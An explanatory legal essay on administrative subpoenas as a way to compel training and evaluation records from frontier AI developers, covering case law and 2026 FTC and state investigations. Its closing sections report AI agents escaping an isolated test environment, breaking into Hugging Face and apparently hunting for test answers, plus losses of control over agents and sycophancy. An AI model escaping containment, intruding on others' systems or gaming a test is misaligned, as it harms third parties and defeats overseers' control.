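# Administrative subpoenas as a model for compelling records from AI developers

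## What is an administrative subpoena?

An administrative subpoena is a demand for documents or testimony that a government agency issues under a statute, without asking a judge first. At common law, a subpoena was a writ ordering a witness to appear before a court. US regulators have had a similar power since at least 1887, when the Interstate Commerce Act let a new railroad commission call witnesses and require companies to produce their books, papers and contracts (Congressional Research Service, *Administrative Subpoenas in Criminal Investigations*, 2012). Most federal agencies now have at least one such power. A recipient can refuse to hand over the records, and the agency must then go to court to get them.

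On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent demands of this kind to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cited an unnamed source who said each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency was investigating possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

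Both companies are frontier developers, meaning that they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws that use the term often define it by the computing power used in training and by revenue. A developer makes a model in a training run, a long computation that uses data to adjust a very large set of numbers. The finished numbers, called model weights, determine how the model turns input into output, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. Developers also run evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. These tests produce transcripts, scores and internal reports.

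Developers publish only part of this material. Regulators need to know whether an administrative subpoena could compel disclosure of the rest, and developers need to know which due-process limits would protect them. "Due-process limits" here means every legal protection a subpoena recipient has, whether under the Constitution, a statute or an agency's own rules.

### How it compares with other demands for evidence

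A search warrant lets an officer enter a place and take what the warrant describes, by force if necessary. The owner can contest the search only afterwards, so a judge or magistrate must first find probable cause. A company that receives a subpoena searches its own files, has time to consult a lawyer, and can usually seek a ruling before it hands anything over. Courts have accepted a lower threshold for subpoenas partly for that reason. According to Just Security's *No Warrant, No Problem*, the records an agency demands need only be relevant to an authorised inquiry, whereas a warrant requires probable cause.

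Administrative subpoenas more closely resemble grand jury subpoenas. A grand jury can investigate on mere suspicion, or just to make sure nobody is breaking the law, and defenders of administrative subpoenas point out that courts have often likened the two. Opponents reply that a grand jury is a body of citizens meant to stand between the government and the people being investigated, while an agency official is part of the government.

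| Instrument | Who issues it | On what showing | When a judge sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative subpoena | An agency, under a statute | None in advance; relevance to a lawful inquiry if the recipient resists | After issue, in an enforcement case or on a recipient's challenge |
| Search warrant | A judge or magistrate, at an officer's request | Probable cause | Before the search |
| Grand jury subpoena | Prosecutors working with a grand jury, through the court's process | No fixed level of suspicion | On a motion to quash, or after a refusal |
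| Congressional subpoena | A committee or either house of Congress | A legitimate legislative purpose | Usually after a refusal, in a contempt prosecution or civil suit |
| Civil discovery | The parties to a lawsuit, usually through their lawyers | Relevance to a claim or defence, in proportion to the case | A judge already presides, and rules if the parties disagree |

Civil discovery needs a lawsuit already under way. An agency can start asking long before it has decided whether to bring one.

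### The main forms

Agencies give these demands various names, including subpoena, summons and civil investigative demand. In a 2002 survey for Congress, the U.S. Department of Justice counted every civil or administrative power to compel documents or testimony, "regardless of name", except those that need a judge's approval.

The simplest form is the document subpoena, which demands existing records. A testimonial subpoena requires a witness to answer questions. Not every agency can issue both. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, can demand records, but the Congressional Research Service notes that their main statute does not let them compel testimony.

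A civil investigative demand (CID) can require written answers as well as documents and testimony. If an AI developer stopped a training run early and nobody wrote down why, a document subpoena would turn up no explanation, but a CID could require the company to give one. The FTC (2025) notes that its consumer protection lawyers may use only CIDs, not ordinary subpoenas, when they investigate unfair or deceptive practices, while its competition lawyers may use either.

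The FTC can also issue a special report order under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, requiring a company to answer questions in writing about its business, conduct and management. The FTC doesn't need to suspect a violation to issue one, and it has used these orders to study whole industries, as in its 2016 report on firms that assert patents. By contrast, the U.S. Code requires the FTC to state in each civil investigative demand (CID) what conduct it is investigating and which law that conduct may have broken.

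### The life of a demand

To investigate a company's safety claims, the FTC could issue a civil investigative demand (CID) under Section 20 of the FTC Act before it starts any proceedings. The FTC approves these demands internally. Under *Compulsory process in investigations* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the Commission passes a resolution authorising compulsory process, after which a single commissioner can issue the demand. The Justice Department found that some other agencies require a vote, while in others one official decides alone. Agency heads have usually delegated the power to subordinates.

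An FTC investigator then serves the demand, which can go to a company anywhere in the United States and in some circumstances abroad. After service, the company's lawyers and FTC staff negotiate over which files to search, what the questions mean and how long the work will take. In the Federal Register (2012), the FTC described a rule that requires a recipient to meet with staff and seriously discuss its concerns before it can file a formal objection.

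A recipient can object by filing a petition to quash, which asks for the demand to be cancelled or narrowed. At the FTC, the full Commission, which authorised the demand, is the first to rule on the petition. Some other statutes let a recipient petition a judge directly.

If the Commission rejects the petition and the company still refuses to comply, the agency has to decide whether to bring an enforcement action, which asks a judge to order compliance. The FTC can file this action itself, but many agencies must ask the Attorney General to do it. That adds a check, because the local US Attorney's office reviews the demand and may decline to pursue it. The Justice Department also found that some statutes state no enforcement mechanism.

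The court proceeding is meant to be brief. The judge usually orders the recipient to show cause why the court should not enforce the demand, then applies a lenient test of authority and relevance. A recipient who wants to question the agency's motives at a hearing, or to obtain evidence about them, must first present facts that justify doing so. If the judge orders compliance, the recipient can appeal immediately, but simply disobeying the order risks punishment for contempt of court.

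### Why an agency needs a court

This dependence on judges goes back to a dispute about railroads. In 1892 the Interstate Commerce Commission received a complaint that the Illinois Steel Company had set up several railroad companies to run its switches and side tracks so that it could get illegally favourable freight rates. The Commission summoned William Brimson, the president and manager of five of them, and asked whether the steel company owned them. On his lawyers' advice, he refused to answer. Two other company officers refused to produce the stock books. The Commission petitioned a federal court to compel all three, but the court dismissed the petition, holding that Congress could not require judges to use their powers to help an administrative inquiry.

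The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Brimson* (1894). Justice Harlan's majority opinion treated the question of whether a witness must answer as an ordinary legal dispute between the government and the witness, which a court could decide. In Harlan's view, only a court could decide it finally, because due process did not allow Congress to let a commission enforce its own orders by "a judgment of fine or imprisonment". He made an exception for certain powers of each house of Congress to discipline its members and compel witnesses. For an agency, he wrote, "there is no such thing as contempt of a subordinate administrative body". A witness commits contempt only by disobeying the court's order, after the court has heard and rejected the witness's objections.

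Three justices dissented in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Brimson*. Justice Brewer objected that the scheme made courts "the mere assistants of a commission", and that punishing a witness for contempt avoided the jury trial that a criminal charge would bring. Recipients today have more often complained that judges check too little of the agency's work.

*Brimson* restricts who may punish a refusal but leaves Congress wide freedom to choose the punishment. Harlan accepted that Congress could make refusal a crime, as it had for railroad inquiries in 1893, with fines of up to $5,000 and up to a year in prison, though only after conviction by a court. Agencies can also apply pressure indirectly. The Federal Maritime Commission told the Justice Department that it could suspend the tariffs of a shipping line that failed to supply information, and a regulator that grants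 licences may count a refusal against an applicant. The FTC does not license AI developers, so it lacks that kind of leverage, but a company that defaults on a special report order can become liable for daily penalties.

An agency can issue an administrative subpoena without a judge's approval, but only a judge can jail or fine a company for contempt if it refuses to comply. It is harder to say how much protection this gives in practice. The Justice Department concluded in 2002 that the courts' role ensured "a good degree of fairness". By contrast, *Administrative Investigations* (Gavoor and Platt, 2022) finds that courts rarely review an agency's investigative steps under general administrative law, and defer heavily to the agency when a subpoena does come before them. Its leading example is LabMD, a medical testing company whose revenue halved within a year during a long FTC investigation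 and whose chief executive closed it in 2014. The harm came from the whole investigation and the litigation around it, so the case is weak evidence about subpoenas alone. It does show that a right to a hearing at the end of the process may be worth little to a company that cannot afford to get that far.

Judicial review also requires both sides to be willing to litigate. Just Security reports that over the past year, the Department of Homeland Security withdrew subpoenas aimed at its online critics when the targets challenged them, so judges never ruled on whether the subpoenas were lawful.

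### How common they are

The Justice Department's survey found about 335 separate administrative subpoena powers in the executive branch. That count is now 24 years old, and it does not show how often agents use each power. Some may go unused while agents rely on others every day.

Nobody has a complete count of the subpoenas themselves. The best figure for a single power concerns the customs summons, which Congress created for investigations of illegal imports and unpaid duties. Immigration and Customs Enforcement agents issued more than 170,000 of them between 2016 and mid-August 2022, or over 25,000 a year, according to a database obtained by the magazine WIRED. CBS News in Chicago reported that agents had used the summons to seek records from schools, abortion clinics and state agencies, a departure from its usual purpose. An internal watchdog had already found in 2017 that Customs and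 Border Protection, part of the same department, regularly broke agency policy when it issued these summonses.

Agencies often send administrative subpoenas to companies that hold records about someone else, and these companies have little reason to pay to contest them. A frontier developer would have much more reason to contest a demand for its own training records, and a judge would then have to decide how much the agency must show to enforce the subpoena.

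## What must an agency show when a court is asked to enforce one?

An agency has to show fairly little to get a court to enforce a subpoena. It needs legal authority for the investigation and a proper purpose, and the records must be relevant to that purpose. The demand must be reasonably specific and not too burdensome, and the agency must have followed the required procedures. It does not need evidence that the recipient has broken the law. The Supreme Court developed most of this test between 1943 and 1964, after requiring much more of agencies for several decades.

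### From suspicion to deference

In 1908 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Harriman v. Interstate Commerce Commission* that the railroad commission could compel testimony only when investigating a specific breach of existing law, not merely because it wanted to recommend new legislation.

The U.S. Supreme Court took the same attitude toward the FTC in *Federal Trade Commission v. American Tobacco Co.* (1924). The FTC had received complaints that tobacco manufacturers were controlling resale prices, and the Senate had passed a resolution directing it to study the tobacco trade. It demanded every letter and telegram that American Tobacco had exchanged with its wholesale customers during 1921, and asked for even more from a competitor, P. Lorillard. When the companies asked what was in the complaints, the FTC refused to give definite information.

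Justice Holmes, writing for the Court, ruled for the companies. The statute gave the FTC access to "documentary evidence", and he reasoned that an agency could not demand all of a company's documents to find out whether any were evidence. It needed some ground for thinking that they were. Searching through everything "in the hope that something will turn up" was, he wrote, contrary to "the first principles of justice". Holmes did not decide whether Congress could authorise such a search, but he said the Court would need the most explicit language before it believed that Congress had meant to. The administrative law scholar Pierce, in *Agency Power to Investigate*, reads the decision as requiring probable cause, but Holmes wrote of a lower standard, a reasonable ground and some evidence that the papers mattered.

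Under this rule, an agency had to wait until signs of wrongdoing reached it some other way. Campbell (1996) argues in *Revoking the "Fishing License"* that the rule kept agencies reactive, since often only the regulated company had the information they needed. The New Deal then gave agencies much larger responsibilities, and wartime agencies needed a lot of information from companies.

The U.S. Supreme Court changed direction in *Endicott Johnson Corp. v. Perkins* (1943). Endicott Johnson made boots and shoes for the government under contracts that set minimum wages and overtime pay. It gave the Secretary of Labor payroll records for the factories named in the contracts, but not for the separate plants where it tanned leather and made rubber heels and cartons, because it believed the law did not cover them. The trial judge chose to settle that question before deciding whether to enforce the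 Secretary's subpoena, and ruled for the company.

Justice Jackson's majority opinion held that the judge should not have tried the question, because Congress had given it to the Secretary. The judge's ruling would have forced her either to decide the question before hearing the evidence or to hold two hearings. The judge had to order production as long as the evidence was "not plainly incompetent or irrelevant to any lawful purpose" of hers. The ruling could have remained narrow, since the statute bound only companies that had chosen to bid for government contracts and the Secretary had already filed a complaint. Justice Murphy still dissented, arguing that because Congress had made the Secretary go to court, it must have wanted judges to do more than routine paperwork.

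Three years later, in *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same approach to businesses that had no government contracts and faced no charge. The Labor Department's wage and hour administrator had subpoenaed payroll records from two newspaper publishers, along with records of the papers they distributed and the news they gathered across state lines. He needed the distribution and newsgathering records because the Fair Labor Standards Act applied only to work connected with interstate commerce. One publisher, in Paterson, New Jersey, sent fewer than 300 of its 23,000 daily copies out of the state. The publishers argued that the administrator was fishing for evidence, and they relied on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures and allows warrants only on probable cause.

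### Why an agency does not need probable cause

Justice Rutledge's short answer for the majority was that nobody had searched anything. No officer had tried to enter the publishers' offices or go through their files against their will. The publishers faced only a court order to produce specified records, and they had been free to object before it was issued.

Lawyers call a demand of this kind a "constructive search", by analogy with a physical search, because the government ends up reading private papers even though no officer goes looking for them. Rutledge thought that judges had confused themselves by taking the analogy too literally. He accepted that the Fourth Amendment might apply, but he adapted its rules for warrants to a demand that the recipient can contest in advance. A court must find that Congress authorised the investigation, that Congress had the power to do so and that the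 documents are relevant, instead of finding probable cause. The subpoena must also specify documents in a way that is "adequate, but not excessive" for the inquiry, a requirement that replaces the warrant's description of the place to be searched and the things to be seized.

There was also a practical reason. An agency issues a subpoena to find out whether anyone has broken the law. If it first had to show that a violation was likely, it would need the results of the investigation before it could begin. Rutledge wrote that the publishers' view would stop much public investigation "at the threshold of inquiry".

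The publishers' case was also weaker because they were corporations. Legislatures had long held broad powers to inspect corporate records, and neither a corporation nor its officers could use the privilege against self-incrimination to withhold them. Rutledge acknowledged that an officious investigation could be ruinously expensive and could turn into persecution, but he relied on judges to refuse unreasonable demands. Murphy, dissenting alone, replied that many people never reached a judge because they had "yielded solely because of the air of authority" behind a demand.

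The Supreme Court went a step further in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), a dispute over an FTC order for special reports. An appeals court had ordered a group of salt producers to stop certain pricing practices, and the companies had filed reports to show they had complied. More than four years later, with no evidence of a violation, the FTC ordered new and much more detailed reports covering prices and terms of sale since January 1944. Morton Salt and International Salt refused, and they too called the order a fishing expedition.

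Jackson assumed for the sake of argument that they were right, and ruled for the FTC anyway. He wrote that courts cannot go fishing for evidence because the Constitution limits them to deciding actual disputes, and that earlier judges had wrongly imposed the same limit on agencies. An agency that has to enforce a law may check whether companies are obeying it, much as a grand jury may. The order was valid if the inquiry was within the FTC's authority, the demand was "not too indefinite" and the information was "reasonably relevant". Jackson's one warning on scope, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, was that an inquiry could be so sweeping and so unrelated to its proper subject that it exceeded the agency's power. He also faulted the companies for never asking the FTC to narrow the order.

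*American Tobacco* turned on what Congress meant, and in *Oklahoma Press* and *Morton Salt* the Court found the statutory language broad enough to support the agencies' demands. Neither opinion formally overruled Holmes. Judges who want to limit a subpoena still quote his line about fishing expeditions, as Campbell found in several decisions from the 1990s.

In the last of the five main cases, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wanted the William Penn Laundry's records for 1958 and 1959. It had already examined those years' tax returns, and the three-year period for reopening them had passed, so it could collect more tax only if it found fraud. The laundry's president, Powell, argued that the IRS had to show grounds for suspecting fraud before it could look again. He relied on the tax code's ban on "unnecessary" examinations, not on the Fourth Amendment.

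In *United States v. Powell* (1964), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Powell's reading of a tax statute because it might seriously hamper the IRS. The majority said the agency had to show four things: a legitimate purpose, an inquiry that may be relevant to that purpose, a need for information it did not already have, and compliance with the required administrative steps. A judge could also look into the reasons for a demand, because the agency was asking to use the court's power and the court must not let anyone abuse it. Campbell reports that a later decision extended the *Powell* test to administrative subpoenas generally.

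### The test, element by element

Courts word the combined test in different ways, and some merge elements that others keep apart.

The agency must show **lawful authority** by pointing to a statute that allows this kind of demand in this kind of investigation. Judges seldom examine that authority closely at this stage. According to Gavoor and Platt, they usually ask whether the agency "plainly" lacks jurisdiction, and one appeals court said in 1996 that it would enforce a procedurally sound subpoena unless the claim of authority was "apocryphal". A company that believes the statute does not cover its business must normally wait to make that argument until the agency brings a case against it.

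When Gavoor and Platt wrote in 2022, courts also deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even when the statute set the limits of the agency's own power. The Supreme Court ended that practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Recipients may now have a better argument that an agency lacks authority, but it may not help them much at the subpoena stage, because the rule against deciding coverage early comes from *Endicott Johnson* and is four decades older than *Chevron*.

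**Proper purpose.** The agency must want the records for a purpose the statute permits. It may not use a subpoena to harass someone or to force a settlement in another dispute, but recipients find bad faith hard to prove.

**Relevance** is easier to show in an enforcement proceeding than at a trial, where the parties' claims have already defined what matters. The judge compares the demand with the agency's account of its investigation, and Gavoor and Platt note that the judge must accept the agency's view of relevance unless it is "obviously wrong". The recipient has to prove irrelevance. An agency can therefore make more records relevant by describing its investigation broadly.

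**Definiteness.** The recipient must be able to tell what the agency wants, and the demand must be no broader than the inquiry justifies. Courts can still enforce very large demands. In *Oklahoma Press*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited two earlier cases in which it had done so. One subpoena sought all of a company's letters, telegrams and account books from a fifteen-month period. The other sought a trade association's correspondence with its members on eighteen subjects over two and a half years.

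**Reasonable burden.** Courts treat the ordinary expense of compliance as part of doing business under regulation. According to court papers that the FTC (2004) published, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, requires the recipient to prove that a demand is unreasonable. The recipient will struggle to do so if the inquiry is lawful and the documents are relevant. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), that court asked whether compliance threatened to disrupt or seriously hinder the normal operations of the business. A large company can rarely say that it does. Gavoor and Platt found very few cases in which a court had quashed a subpoena on this ground. Even in their main example, from 2001, the judge was willing to enforce the subpoena if the agency signed a confidentiality agreement.

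An agency must follow the procedures in its statute and its own rules. If the statute allows only certain officials to issue a demand, or requires the demand to include certain information, a judge can refuse to enforce a demand that doesn't meet those conditions.

*Powell*'s requirement that the agency not already have the information still applies, at least to the IRS. It would seldom help a company resist a subpoena for internal records that had never left its own systems.

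### Where agencies still lose

Recipients have won some of their clearest victories on procedural requirements. In *CFPB v. ACICS* (2017), the D.C. Circuit refused to enforce a CID from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates lending and other financial services. The CFPB had sent it to the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS), which accredited for-profit colleges. As Gavoor and Platt note, the statute requires every CID to state the nature of the conduct under investigation and the law that applies to it. The CFPB had said only that it was investigating possible unlawful acts in connection with accrediting for-profit colleges, and had cited very general provisions of consumer finance law.

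The court held that this was too vague. A judge tests the agency's authority and the relevance of the records against the stated purpose, and can't do so if the agency barely states one. The trial judge had found that the CFPB had no power to investigate accreditation at all, but the appeals court ruled only on the vagueness, which left the CFPB free, in principle, to write a better demand. Congress imposed nearly the same duty on the FTC when it issues CIDs, so *ACICS* gives recipients of those CIDs a useful argument. It is much less useful against a special report order, which the FTC can issue without suspecting a violation.

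Agencies have also lost when they asked for individuals' private financial records. After the savings and loan failures of the late 1980s, regulators routinely subpoenaed the personal financial records of the failed institutions' directors and officers, partly to see whether they had enough money to be worth suing. In *Resolution Trust Corp. v. Walde* (1994), the D.C. Circuit required an "articulable suspicion" of liability before it would enforce a subpoena for that purpose. A year earlier, in *CFTC v. Collins*, another appeals court had required judges to weigh the privacy of personal tax returns against the needs of law enforcement. These decisions would protect a developer's chief executive more than the developer itself, because the Supreme Court said in *Morton Salt* that corporations cannot claim the same right to privacy as individuals.

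Occasionally a recipient wins after the investigation is over. In 2015 an appeals court found that the Labor Department had exceeded its statutory authority by opening a comprehensive investigation of a medical staffing company, and threw out the findings of violations and the awards based on them. A recipient who defeats a subpoena usually gains less, because the agency can often narrow its request and send it again. Gavoor and Platt cite a 2017 ruling against the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that expressly left the agency free to do so.

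### What happens on appeal

The trial judge's decision on whether to enforce a subpoena is usually final. In *McLane Co. v. EEOC* (2017), the EEOC was investigating whether a distribution company's strength test discriminated against women. It subpoenaed the names and contact details of other workers who had taken the test, but the trial judge refused to order the company to provide them. An appeals court reviewed the question without deferring to the judge and reversed.

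The Supreme Court held that the appeals court should have asked only whether the trial judge had abused his discretion, which in practice means making a legal mistake or reaching a decision the facts could not reasonably support. Appeals courts had long reviewed these decisions that way, and the Court agreed with the practice because relevance and burden depend on the details of each demand, which a trial judge is well placed to assess.

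The standard makes a refusal to enforce as hard to overturn as an order to comply. The agency still has an advantage, because it can usually redraft a demand that a court refuses to enforce, while a company cannot take back records it has already produced.

### How little comes from the Due Process Clause

Most of these protections come from sources other than due process, though people often describe them all that way. In *SEC v. Jerry T. O'Brien, Inc.* (1984), quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court said that an objection to a subpoena must rest on the Constitution, on what Congress intended or on the general standards that courts use for enforcement. The rules on definiteness and breadth usually come from the Fourth Amendment. The rules on authority and required steps come mainly from statutes, and in *Powell* the Court was interpreting the tax code.

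The Due Process Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires very little of an agency that is only gathering facts. In *Hannah v. Larche* (1960), Louisiana voting officials objected that the federal Commission on Civil Rights, which was investigating claims that they had kept Black citizens from registering to vote, would not name their accusers or let them cross-examine witnesses. The Supreme Court allowed these procedures. Chief Justice Warren wrote that a general fact-finding investigation did not need "the full panoply of judicial procedures", because it did not decide anyone's legal rights.

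*O'Brien* applied the same reasoning to subpoenas. The Securities and Exchange Commission had been subpoenaing evidence from third parties, and the people under investigation wanted to be told of each new subpoena. The Court held that neither due process nor the privilege against self-incrimination entitled them to notice. Gavoor and Platt summarise the rule as allowing an agency to gather evidence against someone without telling that person.

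Due process matters more once the government tries to punish a recipient for refusing to comply, which under *Brimson* only a court can do. Until then, statutes and the Fourth Amendment provide most of the recipient's protection.

Whether a limit comes from a statute or the Fourth Amendment matters because Congress can change only the statute. It could give AI regulators a new subpoena power without the duty to state a purpose, the requirement that defeated the CFPB in *ACICS*. The Court has been vague about how much of the test is constitutional. Rutledge said that the Fourth Amendment limited these demands "if applicable". Gavoor and Platt point out that in *McLane* the Court said only that *Oklahoma Press* had "implied" that the rule against indefinite subpoenas came from the Fourth Amendment. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which required a warrant for phone-location records, did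 not change the older rules for a company's own books.

### Is the test too weak?

Gavoor and Platt argue that judges do not use the Fourth Amendment to restrain agencies in any meaningful way. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies act, does not provide that restraint either, because an investigation is not a final decision. Pierce similarly writes that companies rarely challenge an agency's investigative demands in court and usually lose when they do.

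That record is not conclusive, because the demands that judges see are a poor sample of the demands that agencies send. Companies and agencies negotiate before anyone goes to court, and an agency may drop a weak request instead of defending it. A high rate of enforcement could mean that judges approve almost anything, or that most bad demands never reach them. Murphy's objection in *Oklahoma Press* is harder to answer, because it concerns people who comply with a bad demand and never appear in a court record.

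Campbell defends the deferential test, arguing that agencies could not regulate effectively without it. An agency has to investigate quickly, and often only the company under investigation knows what happened. He thinks even the modest requirement of suspicion in the savings and loan cases was a mistake. Justice Cardozo made a related point in 1936, dissenting from a decision against the Securities and Exchange Commission. He wrote that the Commission could not arrest or imprison anyone, or even punish contempt. It could only "inquire and report", and the courts could supervise every question it asked.

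The defence is stronger for frontier developers than for most companies. They publish only part of what they know about their models, so a regulator that needed probable cause would often have to wait for a leak, a whistleblower or an accident. They can also afford to go to court, which many of the people Murphy worried about could not. A stricter duty to state the purpose, of the kind the court enforced in *ACICS*, would be much easier for a regulator to meet than a probable-cause rule, because it would have to say what it was investigating without having to prove anything before seeing the records.

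## Which agencies can already demand AI developers' records, and what have they asked for?

No federal statute lets an agency demand records from AI developers simply because they develop AI. The officials who have sent demands since 2023 relied on older laws, mostly consumer protection laws, each covering a particular subject. Since *Endicott Johnson*, judges have rarely let a company argue at the subpoena stage that a law does not apply to it. But the law's subject still affects what an agency asks for and whether it can act on the answers.

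### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and Section 20 lets the FTC issue civil investigative demands to investigate them. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Nothing in the Act refers to dangerous capabilities or to models that escape their developers' control, so the FTC has to connect its questions about them to an injury or to something the company told the public.

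Before FTC staff can use CIDs, the Commission must pass a resolution, which may cover a whole industry. In November 2023 the FTC announced a ten-year omnibus resolution for AI, which the commissioners had approved 3-0. Staff can now start an AI investigation without a new Commission vote. The resolution covers products and services that use AI, that sellers say were made with AI, or that sellers say can detect AI. It defines AI to include machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a set objective.

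The resolution saved the FTC time but did not add to its authority. Four months earlier, in July 2023, the FTC had sent OpenAI a 20-page CID, which *The Washington Post* published. The FTC asked how OpenAI had trained its language models, where the data came from and how the company assessed risks before releasing a model, so it was in effect requesting training and evaluation records. It could justify these requests because ChatGPT had produced false statements about real people and a software bug had exposed some users' data.

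A resolution this broad could cause the FTC difficulty in court. The CFPB lost in *ACICS* because its demand barely described the conduct under investigation, and a CID that referred only to "products and services that use AI" would be even vaguer. The FTC can avoid this problem by describing the conduct in the CID itself. Another problem is that "products and services" plainly covers a chatbot on sale, but perhaps not a model that a developer trains, tests and uses only in its own research. The FTC could reply that the developer uses the internal model to build what it sells, or it could pass another resolution.

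Special report orders under section 6(b) have a wider scope, and the FTC has used them for two studies of AI companies. In January 2024 it sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about the investments by Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft in Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC wanted to know what rights the investors had received and how the deals affected competition; the study was not about safety testing. Its staff published a report a year later.

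The other, more relevant study began in September 2025, when the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, before and after release. The FTC was concerned about harm to children and teenagers. The study showed that the agency is willing to ask about evaluations under section 6(b), although it asked about only one kind of harm from products already on the market.

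### The FTC's 2026 investigation

On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). The FTC had opened the investigation earlier that year, before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue. CBS News reported that the investigation began in the summer.

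METR's inclusion matters because an outside evaluator may hold test results and reports that the developer has never published. The FTC generally cannot bring a consumer protection case against a genuine nonprofit, but Section 20 lets it send a CID to any person who may have relevant material. It could therefore seek evaluation records from METR even if it could never sue METR. If a developer resisted a demand, the FTC might still seek some of the same evidence from someone else.

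The FTC sent CIDs to the two developers on October 14. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cited a source who said that the FTC also planned to make top AI executives testify about their products and to send demands to other AI organisations later. Twelve days afterwards, the FTC sent demands for testimony to Anthropic executives, an FTC spokesperson told Curi (2026) for *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had also received demands, but gave no names.

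The FTC conducts these investigations in private, so the public knows what the CIDs contain only from secondhand accounts. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, reports that the company's filing listed the subjects as consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. That fits what Curi's source said, but neither account shows whether the FTC asked for raw test transcripts or training logs, or only for policies and summaries.

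The FTC routinely investigates marketing and privacy. It has also treated poor data security as an unfair practice for two decades, and a company that exaggerates its safeguards may be deceiving its customers, so the requests about security incidents are less unusual than they look. A practice can be unfair even if the injured person bought nothing from the company. That would help the FTC if a model under test damaged a stranger's computer, but much less if the model did something alarming and nobody outside the company was harmed.

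OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*. Curi reported that Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Curi, Stanciuc and Almazora described no petition to quash or lawsuit against the demands. This is weak evidence that nobody has objected, because the companies may still be negotiating with FTC staff and a reporter could easily miss a petition filed with the Commission.

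### State attorneys general

Every state has a law against deceptive business practices, and attorneys general can usually demand evidence before they sue. In New York, section 63(12) of the Executive Law lets the attorney general issue subpoenas while investigating repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. In California, the Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the attorney general, subpoena records on subjects within their jurisdiction. A state must have a connection to the conduct, such as harm to its residents, but popular AI products have users in every state.

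States were using these powers to investigate chatbot developers before 2026. In August 2025, for example, the Texas attorney general sent civil investigative demands (CIDs) to Meta and Character.AI about whether they had misleadingly presented chatbots as mental health tools.

The largest demand came on June 12, 2026, when the New York attorney general's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, according to Today.Az's *OpenAI investigated by 42 US State attorneys general over safety* (2026). OpenAI had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public only days before (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* passage that lists the subjects. Most concerned customers: advertising, ways of keeping users engaged, personal and health data, and the treatment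 of minors and older people. The states also asked for documents on "deep learning models" and on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should not.

Sycophancy illustrates how a consumer law can reach technical records. A model can learn to flatter users if its training rewards answers they like. To find out whether OpenAI knew about the problem, investigators would want its tests for sycophancy, its decisions about training methods and perhaps results from earlier versions of the model. These training and evaluation records bear on a harm to users that state law plainly covers. OpenAI said it intended to engage constructively with the attorneys general.

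Several states have also sued OpenAI. Florida had sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in June, alleging deceptive practices and negligence. On October 14, the day of the FTC's demands, eight more states sued the company under their consumer protection laws. Curi reported that they accused it of misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. The June subpoena covered similar subjects, but that does not prove that the eight states used records from it.

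### California and the Hugging Face break-in

California's investigation went furthest into internal testing. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents escaped a test environment meant to be isolated from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says in its complaint that about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the answers to the test.

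California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30. The subpoena followed a series of incidents involving the company's models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Bonta sued less than seven weeks later, on November 16. He probably could not have sued so soon if he had needed a court to enforce the subpoena.

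According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had told the public about 27. This is the best evidence so far that a state investigation can bring out safety information that a developer has not published. However, the figures come from one side of a lawsuit, and OpenAI may have given the higher number in voluntary discussions instead of in response to the subpoena. The count also doesn't show what happened in each incident, as the logs would.

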